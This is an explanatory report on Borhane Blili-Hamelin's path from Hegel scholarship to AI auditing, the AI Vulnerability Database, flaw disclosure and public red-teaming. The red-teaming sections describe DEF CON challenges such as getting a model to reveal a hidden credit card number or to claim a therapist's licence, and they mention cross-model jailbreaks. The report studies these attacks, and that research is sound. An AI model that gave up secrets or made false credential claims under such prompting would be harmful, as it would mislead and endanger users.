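# Borhane Blili-Hamelin: from philosophy to AI risk and evaluation research

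## Who is Borhane Blili-Hamelin, and how did he come to AI from philosophy?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin is a philosopher by training who works on how people test and audit AI systems and report their flaws. He has helped run the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open database and taxonomy of flaws in AI systems, and he co-wrote a 2025 paper urging researchers to stop treating artificial general intelligence as the field's guiding goal. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2019 with a dissertation on Hegel, and joined the Canadian bank TD as a data scientist in March 2025.

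Four terms recur in his work. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that researchers use to score and compare AI models on a task. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system, and of how its owner governs it, against stated requirements. Red-teaming tests a system by having people deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. Hendrix noted in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025) that OpenAI's charter defines it in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

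### A training in German philosophy

Blili-Hamelin's CV, which runs up to May 2019, lists three degrees, all in philosophy. He took a first-class honours BA at McGill University in Montreal (2004–07), with a minor in music technologies. For his MA at the Université de Montréal (2007–09), he wrote a thesis in French on a problem about freedom in the ethics of Theodor Adorno, the twentieth-century German philosopher and critic of modern society. He then moved to New York for a PhD at Columbia, which he began in 2009 and received on 23 May 2019. Frederick Neuhouser, who has written at length on Hegel's social philosophy, sponsored the dissertation. The other committee members were Axel Honneth, Wolfgang Mann and Lydia Goehr.

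His specialities were German philosophy from the 18th to the 20th century, social and political philosophy, and metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. His coursework included several seminars on Hegel, others on Kant, Fichte and Nietzsche, and one titled "What Are Values?". From 2013 to 2016 he helped to organise the New York German Idealism Workshop. Nothing in the CV relates to AI, and the only technical training it lists is the undergraduate minor.

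The dissertation, *Topography of the Splintered World: Hegel and the Disagreements of Right*, examines a puzzle in the *Philosophy of Right*, the book in which G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) explained his views on law, morality, the family, the market and the state. On Blili-Hamelin's reading, Hegel thinks that serious and painful disagreement among reasonable people is inherent in intellectual, moral and social life. Ignorance and bad faith no doubt cause some of it, but people would go on disagreeing about what matters even without them.

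Hegel also holds that reason can explain everything there is and that it leaves no significant question without an adequate answer. But if reasonable people can never settle certain disagreements about how to live, then at least some important practical questions have no fully adequate answer, and reason seems to fall short. Interpreters have traditionally thought that the two views are incompatible.

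Blili-Hamelin's solution is to change what reason has to explain. What he calls a "topographic explanation" shows why the world has a structure in which the disputed question must stay open, and why such a world is still "a worthy home for our deepest aspirations". To take an invented example, suppose two reasonable people disagree about whether a man should give up his career to look after a sick parent. A topographic explanation would leave their disagreement unsettled and show that modern society requires people to be both family members and independent workers, that both roles are worth having, and that no rearrangement of society could remove every conflict between them.

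The second half of the task, the part about a worthy home, matters a good deal because the first half is only a diagnosis. Someone told only that "people will always fight over this" would naturally shrug or despair.

This may not give Hegel everything he wanted. Explaining why a question has no full answer doesn't answer it, so a reader who takes Hegel's ambition literally will say the problem remains unsolved. Blili-Hamelin could reply that an open question is not a failure of reason as long as we understand why it is open. The dissertation's strategy therefore requires Hegel's claim to be that reason leaves nothing unintelligible, rather than that it settles every question.

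During his doctorate, he also co-organised and led a philosophy and critical thinking programme at the Rose M. Singer Center, the women's jail on Rikers Island in New York. It ran in spring 2016, autumn 2016 and spring 2017, with six weekly workshops each time. He later used facilitated workshops in his AI work too, bringing together people with very different backgrounds to work on a problem.

### After the doctorate

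Little is documented about what he did straight after the degree. The best clue is Open Post Academics, a volunteer community for people with PhDs who want to use their expertise outside universities. He was its co-director by early 2022, but it is unclear when he joined.

From January to March 2020, the group ran an eight-week fellowship sponsored by Mozilla's Open Leaders X programme. In 2021, with a grant from the nonprofit Code for Science and Society, it held a series of workshops on how PhDs from every field could help make a "data driven world" fair and safe. Blili-Hamelin co-wrote the toolkit from those workshops, so he very probably took part in them. There is no comparable evidence that he was at the fellowship.

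He later studied the career change he had made himself. *Leaving the Academy* (Duckles, Blili-Hamelin and Bhattacharya, 2023) reports a survey of 209 people with doctorates who had left academia, which asked what advice they would give to others. Volunteers from the community helped choose the research questions, write the survey and sort the answers into themes. Respondents overwhelmingly said to start early, talk to people in other lines of work, and stop thinking of leaving as failure. Their optimism may not be representative, because the survey reached only people who had left and were willing to talk about it, 80% of them in North America, and missed anyone who had tried to leave and gone back.

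### Into AI through Mozilla

His move into AI is first visible in July 2021, when he wrote the proposal for a project called Accountability Case Labs. The project was part of the Mozilla Festival, or MozFest, a gathering of technologists, activists, artists and researchers run by the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The festival had run volunteer working groups on "trustworthy AI" since 2020. In 2021 it added Civil Society Actors for Trustworthy AI, a group for people outside industry and government, which MozillaWiki's *Working Groups* describes as open to activists, artists, journalists, organisers and researchers. Its first cohort of eight projects began work in October 2021, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Making Trustworthy AI Real*. Accountability Case Labs was one of them, with Blili-Hamelin as founder and lead.

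In Accountability Case Labs' *Roadmap & Milestones*, Blili-Hamelin started from the premise that holding anyone to account for an AI system takes a "dizzying range of expertise". Lawyers, data scientists, auditors, security engineers and human-rights workers all have a part, but they tend to keep to their own circles, lack a common language, and find it hard to connect their own decisions with the larger aim. His solution was to bring 25 to 35 of these people together at an event to work through one real case. He explicitly ruled academic papers out of scope.

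The first event, on 26 January 2022, was about Twitter's "bias bounty", a contest that rewarded outsiders for showing harmful bias in one of the company's algorithms. Kyra Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi presented the programme. The second, at MozFest on 8 March, was about ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots and alerts the police. Participants studied a motion for a US court to examine whether ShotSpotter's output was reliable enough to serve as evidence. On 11 March the team held another MozFest session, this one about its own exploratory interviews and survey of people working on accountability. A workshop on the role of the courts followed in June at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology.

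The roadmap also contains two sets of definitions, written a year apart, and the difference between them gives a fair idea of where he was heading. In the 2021 version, he gathered accounts of accountability from several fields, including moral philosophy, where he pointed readers to a debate between David Shoemaker and Angela Smith over whether accountability is one of several kinds of moral responsibility or whether a single theory covers them all. The 2022 version still included philosophy, but he took the working definition from the study of auditing. He led with a paraphrase of *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power, in which accountability means judging one another's actions "in a way that has real consequences". Institutions do this through standard methods, called audits, and an algorithmic audit uses such methods to judge an algorithm.

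He was also a "wrangler" for the 2022 festival, MozFest's term for someone who leads one of the programme's themed spaces, and his space was "Rethinking Power & Ethics". In his biography in MozFest's *Insights from the Accountability Case Labs project* (2022), he explained how the two halves of his career fit together. He described more than twelve years of academic research on how people have dealt with ethical and social problems in periods of rapid change, above all the industrial and political revolutions of the late 18th and early 19th centuries and the social and technological ruptures of the mid-20th. Those are roughly the times of Hegel and Adorno, and seen this way, AI brings another period of rapid change for him to study.

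This story may be a little too neat. Three years earlier, in the abstract of his dissertation, he had described his work on Hegel as a study of disagreement and explanation, and had not mentioned technology or rapid change. People redescribe their past work when they change fields (respondents to *Leaving the Academy* commonly advised it), and the new description can still be true. But disagreement is the easier theme to trace from his early work to his later work.

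Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix, who hosts a podcast for Tech Policy Press, that AGI had not meant much to him until fairly recently. In spring 2023 the researcher Talia Ringer proposed gathering a large group to write a position paper criticising AGI. Blili-Hamelin came to the topic through a different question. He and a colleague, Leif Hancox-Li, had been comparing critiques of research on human intelligence with critiques of AI evaluation, and were surprised to find that both sets of critics had reached the same conclusions about how researchers define what they want to measure. Asked why AGI was the wrong goal, he said that any notion of intelligence involves a view of what is desirable, so "disagreements about what matters" come with the subject. The 2019 abstract has nearly the same phrase. He did not mention Hegel in the interview's answer, so the link is an inference, but the resemblance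 seems unlikely to be accidental.

### Posts since 2022

A handful of volunteers coded the first version of AVID's website over the 2022 holidays and put it online in January 2023. Its parent body, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), was recognized as a US nonprofit that April. At the time of AVID's *2023 in review*, Blili-Hamelin was an officer of ARVA and a senior consultant at BABL AI, where he worked on algorithmic audits. He was also an affiliate of Data & Society, a New York research institute with which he studied red-teaming, and held a 2023–24 Magic Grant, a project award from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation. He is also sometimes called AVID's "taxonomy lead", as in the Brown Institute's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*.

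Accountability Case Labs lists two contributors with apparent links to these later posts: Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, and Ranjit Singh, a researcher at Data & Society. The Mozilla project may have led to his later work, or he may equally have known them already and invited them to contribute.

In the podcast, released on 9 March 2025, Blili-Hamelin said that he had started as a data scientist at TD "just this week". He added that he had done the work on the AGI paper before joining, that it had no connection with the bank, and that the opinions were his own.

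| Date | Post or role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to at least September 2022 | Founder and lead, Accountability Case Labs | Accountability Case Labs |
| 2022 | Wrangler at the Mozilla Festival; co-director, Open Post Academics (start date unknown) | MozFest |
| By the end of 2023 | Officer, ARVA, the parent of AVID | AVID |
| By the end of 2023 | Senior consultant, BABL AI (start date unknown) | AVID |
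| By the end of 2023 | Affiliate, Data & Society | AVID |
| March 2025 | Data scientist, TD | Hendrix |

It is harder to tell which of these posts he still holds in late 2026. Two institutional biographies still online in 2026, Data & Society's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin* and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*, list him as an officer of ARVA and a senior consultant at BABL AI, and neither mentions TD. This probably doesn't contradict the podcast, because the Data & Society biography already had the same wording in July 2024, before he took the job at the bank, and seems not to have been updated since. It is therefore no evidence that he isn't at TD, and very weak evidence that he still holds the positions at ARVA and BABL AI.

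AVID was still active in early 2026, when Majumdar announced a major update in *What's New in AVID*, but that does not show whether Blili-Hamelin was still an officer. His current status at ARVA, BABL AI and Data & Society is unconfirmed. So is his current employment at TD, where the only firm date is the week he started.

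## What did he do in AI auditing and in the public recording of AI flaws?

BABL AI, the firm where Blili-Hamelin was a senior consultant, has audited and certified AI systems since 2018. It also advises companies on responsible AI and runs online courses (Werner, 2024, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute*). The clearest record of his work there is *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to conduct audits. All six authors worked for BABL AI, and the paper lists Khoa Lam, Benjamin Lange and Blili-Hamelin as equal contributors.

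They wrote it because lawmakers had begun to demand AI "audits" without telling auditors what to do. The word covered journalists probing a system from outside, consultants working alongside a company, and staff checking their own employer's product. A shareholder who reads audited accounts has a fair idea of what the accountant checked and against which standards, but someone who reads that a hiring tool has "passed an audit" has almost no idea. The paper tries to close that gap by modeling AI audits on financial audits.

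### The criterion audit

In a criterion audit, an independent outside auditor decides whether a particular system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first turns those requirements into criteria, each of which they can verify from evidence and judge unambiguously. The system complies only if it satisfies all of them. For example, "A named committee is responsible for the risk of bias, and its duties are clearly defined" is a workable criterion, but "The company takes fairness seriously" is not.

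Lam and colleagues set four conditions. The criteria must be standard and public, so readers know what a pass means. The audit must measure compliance with a specific law or standard, rather than whether the system is good in general. Auditors need standardised training, accreditation and a professional code. The auditor must publish at least some of the results, though the company can withhold security details and trade secrets.

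The paper's biggest borrowing from finance is the division of labour. In a financial audit, a company prepares its own accounts and the auditor examines them. Likewise, under the paper's approach, called "indirect verification", the company tests its own algorithm and the auditor checks the quality of that work. The authors worry that auditors who ran the tests themselves would then be judging their own work.

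That argument isn't obviously right. We don't usually consider a food inspector less independent for taking her own samples, and the company she inspects has a much stronger motive than she does to skew the results. The paper acknowledges that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Its argument about cost is more convincing, since some organisations rely on hundreds of algorithms.

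An engagement has five stages:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and how the company runs it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where they are thin, and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
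4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may first correct factual errors.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

### New York's hiring law

The paper's worked example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021 and whose final rule took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results beforehand.

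The central figure in that summary is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70 |

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer complies whether the ratio it publishes is 0.70 or 0.20. Lam and colleagues add a threshold of 0.8, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment practice. If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify why the group is at a disadvantage, and the tool can still satisfy the criterion if the auditor accepts the explanation.

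Their criteria also require the company to calculate whether the gap could be due to chance. If the tool in the example treated men and women alike, a gap this wide would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. With only 40 applicants of each sex, selecting 20 men and 14 women would give the same ratio of 0.70, but a gap this wide would occur by chance about 17 times in 100.

An audit's result also depends on what counts as "selected". Lam and colleagues describe a tool that shows recruiters candidates over several pages, and those on the first page are far more likely to get an interview. Such a tool could recommend men and women at equal rates and still put mostly men on the first page, which an auditor who looked only at recommendations would miss. The paper therefore adds two sections that the law doesn't require. The three criteria on risk assessment should uncover problems like the page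 order, and the three on governance require someone with real influence over the product to be accountable for bias. The other eight criteria cover the statistics.

The law is a poor test of the criterion audit. Lam and colleagues, who had carried out audits under it, complain that it doesn't require a tool to pass or an employer to fix anything, and that it relies entirely on employers to post their own results. They cite early research on how employers used that discretion, including a 2024 study titled *Null Compliance*. Disappointing results would count against the law more than against the method. But they would also expose a weakness that Lam and colleagues admit is built into the method, because a criterion audit can be only as demanding as the rule it is based on.

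### Who pays the auditor?

The main objection to this kind of audit is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is easy to satisfy will win more clients. Accountants call the search for a friendly verdict "opinion shopping", and Lam and colleagues say little or nothing prevents it in AI auditing. An auditing firm that adopts strict independence rules may lose business to one that doesn't.

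They also draw on the "regress of mistrust", an idea from Michael Power, the accounting scholar whose definition of accountability Blili-Hamelin had used at Accountability Case Labs. With an audit, the public no longer has to trust the company but has to trust the auditor, so someone must then audit the auditor. Finance has dealt with this imperfectly, through regulators and about two hundred years of experience with independence rules, but AI auditing has few such institutions. The authors disclose that their employer had used the framework commercially since 2022 and that wide adoption of audits is in their business interest.

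In *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, BABL AI explains that it questions prospective clients before the audit and gives guidance to those who aren't ready. This is sensible, but it probably keeps most companies that would fail from reaching the audit, so the public would learn very little from a high pass rate. An audit can end in "Pass", "Minor Remediations" or "Fail". The firm drafts a public report where a regulator requires one, which is weaker than the paper's condition that some results always be public. It also admits that "companies can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

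Lam and colleagues write that these audits exist to provide "comfort", and for now some of that comfort is likely to be false. A certificate is decent evidence that a company did the tests, kept its documents in order and made somebody responsible for bias, but much weaker evidence that the tool is fair.

### AVID and the organisation behind it

An audit of this kind needs the company's cooperation, but AVID mostly doesn't, because anyone can submit a flaw they have found. Subho Majumdar, a machine-learning scientist, founded AVID and announced its first release in *Introducing AVID v0.1*. According to AVID, Nathan Butters, a product manager at Salesforce, and Brian Pendleton, a security researcher, were founding directors of its parent nonprofit, ARVA.

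The model is the CVE system in cybersecurity (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. AVID has two kinds of record. A report documents one occurrence of a failure, and a "vulnerability" is a failure that recurs, with reports as its evidence. AVID's *Database* grades reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

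- An issue rests on one example or a handful.
- An advisory is a qualitative judgement drawn from several incidents.
- A measurement has a dataset and a metric behind it.
- A detection is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or fails a statistical test.

AVID is more technical than the AI Incident Database, an older collection of cases in which deployed systems failed. AVID aims to record details that others can reproduce, down to the specific model and dataset.

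AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes the taxonomy's two ways of sorting these failures. The "effect view" is for auditors and divides risks into security, ethics and performance, each with categories and subcategories. The "lifecycle view" is for developers and has six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. A record can therefore show both the kind of harm that occurred and the stage where a developer might look for it.

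Blili-Hamelin's contribution to the first taxonomy is hard to isolate because a small group put it together from months of discussion. His work as taxonomy lead is clearer in what followed. AVID started a taxonomy working group in July 2023, and Brown Institute's *AVID* describes a plan, supported by his Magic Grant, for a community-led taxonomy and editorial process with workshops and user studies. He had tried a similar approach at Accountability Case Labs.

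As an officer, he worked on standards for finding and disclosing flaws, according to Data & Society, and coordinated AVID's part in a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference. He was also one of four people who represented ARVA when it answered a US government agency's questions about AI accountability. The response proposed the handling of cybersecurity vulnerabilities as a model.

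### One entry in the database

The first vulnerability in the catalogue, AVID-2022-V001, concerns bert-base-uncased, a language model Google released in 2018 that predicts missing words in a sentence. According to AVID (2022), the model's completions show significant gender bias and perpetuate negative stereotypes about women.

Two reports, both detections, support the entry. One used HONEST, a metric for how often a model completes a sentence with something hurtful. The other used WinoBias, a dataset of sentences that mention professions. According to AVID (2022), the model had to fill in the pronouns. In invented sentences such as "The nurse said that ___ was late", a model that nearly always chose "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers would do badly. Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, are credited. The entry falls under ethics, in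 the subcategory "group fairness", at the evaluation stage.

A developer planning to build a CV-screening tool on this model could learn about the problem in a minute and repeat the test. It is less clear who should act on it. The contributors listed Hugging Face as the deployer and left the developer field blank, and the entry gives no fix.

Bias of this kind also does not fit well into the cybersecurity model. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that problems in machine-learning models must meet thresholds of statistical validity, and that many serious reports of bias may not count as vulnerabilities under the CVE definition. This is a good argument for a separate database, and it also means that a CVE-style number can't by itself establish whether a flaw exists.

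### How big is it now?

AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. By 17 March 2026 it listed 40 vulnerabilities and more than 700 reports. Almost all of these reports have 2026 numbers, while 5 have 2022 numbers, 3 have 2023 numbers, none have 2024 numbers and 25 have 2025 numbers. A later record, numbered R1001 (AVID, 2026), suggests that the 2026 series has since passed 1,000.

These totals greatly overstate how many separate problems people have found. Most of the 2026 reports come from automated scanners, and AVID files a new report for each test on each model. On 17 March, 75 reports came from running one scanner, garak, on a single model. Their one-line descriptions record only that the test took place, so a reader has to open each report to learn how the model did.

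In the relaunch of early 2026, Majumdar also restricted new entries to general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, agents and the tools for building them. He paused new vulnerability entries because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. He also made AVID's taxonomy one of several that users can apply to the same evidence, so a security team and a policy team can now classify the same failure differently.

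Voluntary reporting can give false comfort as easily as a paid audit can. AVID tells companies they don't have to open their models to it, so it learns about proprietary systems mainly from outsiders. A model may have no entries because it is safe or because nobody has examined it.

Open catalogues can also fill up with flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that AI had made up 54 of 55 CVEs from one online repository, yet they had reached the US government's official database. AVID imports CVEs, and one of its new tools automatically drafts a report from a web address, so AVID could also take in made-up flaws unless somebody checks.

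### Protecting the people who report flaws

Outsiders who test commercial AI systems risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the terms of service. Blili-Hamelin co-wrote an open letter and an accompanying research paper that asked AI companies for a voluntary "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. In Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues' *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, ARVA argued that such policies could also help companies learn to act on what researchers tell them. The proposal's weakness is that companies can refuse, and they have more reason to do so if they have more to hide.

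He also took part in the US government's consultations with outside groups. ARVA and BABL AI were both in the first cohort of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST, the US standards agency, announced in February 2024 (NIST, 2024). On 3 December 2024 he attended the consortium's members-only plenary for BABL AI, where he and representatives of 280 organisations reviewed the year's work and discussed priorities for the next. In an article publicising the firm, Werner quotes him as saying that the meeting "left me feeling hopeful", but doesn't describe any proposal he made there.

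*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors, set out the fullest plan for flaw disclosure. Blili-Hamelin was very probably one of them, given his earlier letter and his work on disclosure at ARVA, but this is unconfirmed. Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, summarised the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). They wrote that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer, even when the same flaw affects others. AVID's list supports the point about shared flaws, with dozens of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safety limits) that worked on more than one model.

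The paper proposed a standard AI Flaw Report, legal wording that companies could adopt to protect good-faith researchers, and "flaw bounties", which would extend the idea behind the Twitter contest that Accountability Case Labs studied in 2022. It also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to every company it concerns. The center is probably the most useful proposal, because a lone researcher can't easily work out which other companies' systems have the same flaw.

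There is little evidence that AI companies have adopted the plan. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has some of the same aims and treats security vulnerabilities separately from flaws in a model's behaviour, but Transluce evaluates other developers' systems. In July 2026 nearly 40 technology companies, including Microsoft, formed an alliance that will work partly on disclosing vulnerabilities in AI products. The alliance has no known connection with the 2025 paper. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among its first members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

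## What did his research on red-teaming find and recommend?

Blili-Hamelin's research on red-teaming began in August 2023 at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran a public contest there, the Generative Red Team event, with support from the White House. Eight developers opened their language models to it: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. AVID was a community partner and Blili-Hamelin coordinated its work, according to Data & Society, but little is on record about what that involved.

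Participants had 50 minutes and a list of 21 challenges. They scored points as in a capture-the-flag contest, where hackers solve set problems. One challenge was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others were to get it to say that one group of people is less valuable than others, or to claim a qualification such as a therapist's licence.

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,200 people took part in the red-teaming event. Each challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions, for a total of at least 21,000, and judges accepted about half of them. More than 1,000 submissions extracted the credit card number.

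People who tried to break the models of 2023 succeeded fairly easily. The figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into the same failures, because these participants were looking for them.

The organisers published the conversations as an open dataset, which became the basis of a bounty programme in 2024. Researchers from Data & Society and ARVA also attended to study the event. Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues were fairly critical of it, even though his organisation, ARVA, had helped to host it.

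### The 2023 policy brief

Friedler published the brief in October 2023 with Ranjit Singh, Blili-Hamelin, Jacob Metcalf and Brian J. Chen. They drew on their observations at DEF CON, ongoing interviews and earlier research. The brief was timely because on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that made red-teaming a central part of US policy on AI safety.

Friedler and colleagues mainly argue that red-teaming works well for finding specific faults in a technical system, but badly for judging what happens once people start to use it. Its usefulness depends largely on whether everyone would agree that the tester has found a fault. Everyone would agree that a model shouldn't reveal a credit card number, but people will disagree about whether a model is "unfair" because they define fairness differently. Friedler and colleagues also warn against treating red-teaming as a seal of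 approval, since a team can only report on the tests it ran.

They make four recommendations:

- Use red-teaming together with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.
- Give outsiders real access to the system, and disclose what they find.
- State openly what the exercise can and can't assess.
- Have the staff and money to fix problems in place before the exercise starts.

The advice is sensible, but parts of it conflict. The authors want testers to look for both well-defined flaws and "unknown unknowns", the failures nobody thought to look for. DEF CON's fixed list ruled out the second kind, so some participants thought the event wasn't red-teaming. A tester with a fixed list can still discover a new way to cause a known failure, but she is much less likely to discover a kind of harm that isn't on the list.

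### The 2025 report

The full study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), came out sixteen months later. Singh led the Data & Society half of the team, and Blili-Hamelin led the ARVA half, which included Carol Anderson and Beth Duckles, his co-author on *Leaving the Academy*. The team reviewed the literature, observed three public red-teaming events and conducted 26 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can depart from it. They interviewed developers' safety staff, auditors, security specialists, academics and students who had competed at DEF CON.

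Nearly all the interviews they quote date from the second half of 2023, so the interviews are good evidence of what people in the field were arguing about then, but much weaker evidence of how common any practice was then or is now.

Singh and colleagues found that red-teaming a generative AI system had mostly come to mean typing prompts into a finished model and looking for bad replies. In the military and in computer security, red teams also examine the people and procedures around a system, and are supposed to question habits that the organisation has stopped noticing. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," said a security specialist whom the authors call Will. His job was to tell clients that they needed a risk assessment. The team thinks AI developers should recover this wider role for red-teaming.

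They also found that a red team's instructions shape its results. In 2022 Anthropic told paid crowdworkers to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. This approach can turn up unexpected harms, but it can't ensure that the workers cover everything important. A list of harms like DEF CON's addresses that problem, but Paras, who works on responsible AI, had noticed that people with a list tend to rely on it even when they are free to go beyond it. Singh and colleagues conclude that open instructions are better for finding new harms and specific ones for checking for known harms. This resolves most of the tension in the 2023 brief, provided that nobody expects one exercise to do both well.

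The choice of testers matters for similar reasons. The interviewees described three kinds of useful knowledge: how AI systems work, how a field such as medicine works, and what life is like in a particular community. One student at DEF CON, who chose the name GNAReddy, asked a model about her small home town in India and got a generic answer. A security engineer from elsewhere would probably not have thought to ask, and couldn't have judged the answer.

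The worst problems often came after the tests. Companies rarely told outside testers what they had done with the findings. Some testers had signed confidentiality agreements, which were meant to let companies share unfinished models safely. These testers worried that if they discussed a problem with the company, they could no longer write about it publicly, so they often decided not to tell the company.

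Fixing one problem can also create another. Image generators tended to show chief executives as white men, so developers added words about diversity to users' prompts behind the scenes. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers, and most people blamed this technique.

### What a clean result is worth

Paras compared red-teaming to an antigen test for COVID-19. A positive result means you very likely have the problem, but a negative result is only weak evidence that you don't.

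Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one out of every 10,000 conversations. A team that tried 1,000 conversations at random would miss it about 90% of the time. A skilled team does better, but it is hard to know how much better, so even a long search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Paras said that safety has to be established in a separate measurement phase, and that what counts as measurement in that phase was still "completely up for grabs".

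The report's recommendations are looser than the brief's. Singh and colleagues want red-teaming to become a continuing public inquiry into how AI systems fail, in which testers examine the model and also the company and society around it. They want developers to answer for what they do with the public's findings. They also object that the public gets to test systems only after companies have built them, and call for a wider discussion of the safety that people can reasonably expect.

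A company can check whether it has followed the 2023 brief, but it would struggle to check whether it has adopted a "critical thinking mindset". The authors have a reason for this vagueness, because red teams exist to disrupt predictable thinking, and a team that works from a standard checklist becomes predictable. But such a vague recommendation gives regulators very little that they can require.

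Blili-Hamelin's Magic Grant from the Brown Institute supported his red-teaming research. According to the institute, the research question was whether red-teaming could empower communities "to recognize and prevent generative AI harms". His Data & Society biography describes his research there in almost the same words. Judging by this similarity, Data & Society was probably the main partner, and the 2025 report was probably the main output, alongside the work on AVID's taxonomy.

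### Why involve the public at all?

In *Experimental Publics*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia published two months after the report, Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin (2025) considered whether testing should be left to professionals. They used 28 interviews and the same fieldwork, and approached the question through a 1920s debate between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey.

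Lippmann thought modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to hold an informed opinion on every public question. He therefore thought experts should do most of the governing, and the public should back or oppose them through votes, strikes and boycotts. Dewey replied that experts who never hear from the public can't know what it needs. He thought people form a "public" when a shared problem affects them, and that democracy depends on their being able to find one another and work out what they want.

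The authors side mostly with Dewey, though they treat the two positions as ends of a spectrum. They call the groups that gather to test AI "experimental publics". These groups are temporary and form when nobody is sure what a technology will do or who should have a say in it.

Such a group can give two kinds of feedback. Suppose a student gets a chatbot to insult her religion. If the developer adds the conversation to a dataset and adjusts its filters, her feedback is "instrumental", meaning that it is used to improve the product. If she and her classmates start to discuss whether their college should use the chatbot, and who should be responsible for it, the feedback is "deliberative". The authors think both are necessary. They place Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge to find failures in image generators, at the instrumental end, and an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma,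 where participants explored uses of AI in Black life, at the deliberative end. They treat DEF CON as a mixture of the two.

They argue that public testing can reveal harms that experts overlook and challenge assumptions in a system's design, but that it complements expert audits and regulation and can't replace them. They recommend that developers and others who want public input build lasting ways to collect both kinds of feedback. They also deny that there is a single "public interest" to measure a model against, which fits Blili-Hamelin's earlier interest in disagreement among reasonable people.

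The distinction is useful, but the case for red-teaming as a form of deliberation is weak. The paper's best example of deliberative feedback is the protest by artists against AI-generated art, which the artists organised without red-teaming. The research also gives few if any examples of discussion at an event changing what a developer built. Reviews of the events were mixed. Amari, a student at DEF CON, wanted many more people from the Black community to have the same chance. Zuri, another student, liked the idea of shifting power but suspected that companies were "just harvesting data". A participant in Greenwood thought the event asked too much of beginners and compared it to giving "caviar to a baby".

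### Experts, machines and outsiders

The artist Eryk Salvaggio, whom the team interviewed, had a rule for choosing red-teamers. Blili-Hamelin, who warned that he might be misquoting, told Hendrix that the rule was to ask yourself whether you understand how a person thinks, and "if you do, you've got the wrong person". You can already guess what people who think like you will try.

Salvaggio answered by describing a red-teaming event he had attended at a conference, apparently DEF CON. The testers were whoever was at the conference, and the organisers had decided the methods and access in advance. He had come with other artists who were used to hacking image generators and language models, and he said that "nothing in that setup made any sense to us".

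Zhì, an AI governance expert whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, had nearly the opposite complaint, that developers were recruiting "literally people you pick off the street", and asked why anyone should believe their results. Professional testers are trained, and they know how a model connects to the software around it and where such systems usually break.

Some tests also can't be public. In a 2024 RAND Corporation study, for example, teams role-played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, so that researchers could compare the plans.

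Evidence also supports the complaint about quality. Anthropic found that some of its crowdworkers used a template to produce near-identical attacks, with little thought about whether they were useful. It also found that public exercises tend to turn up general types of harm and few detailed threats. But the template problem probably has as much to do with pay as with skill, because people paid by the task will look for shortcuts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) makes the related point that red-teaming is labour, and that the public knows very little about how companies organise it.

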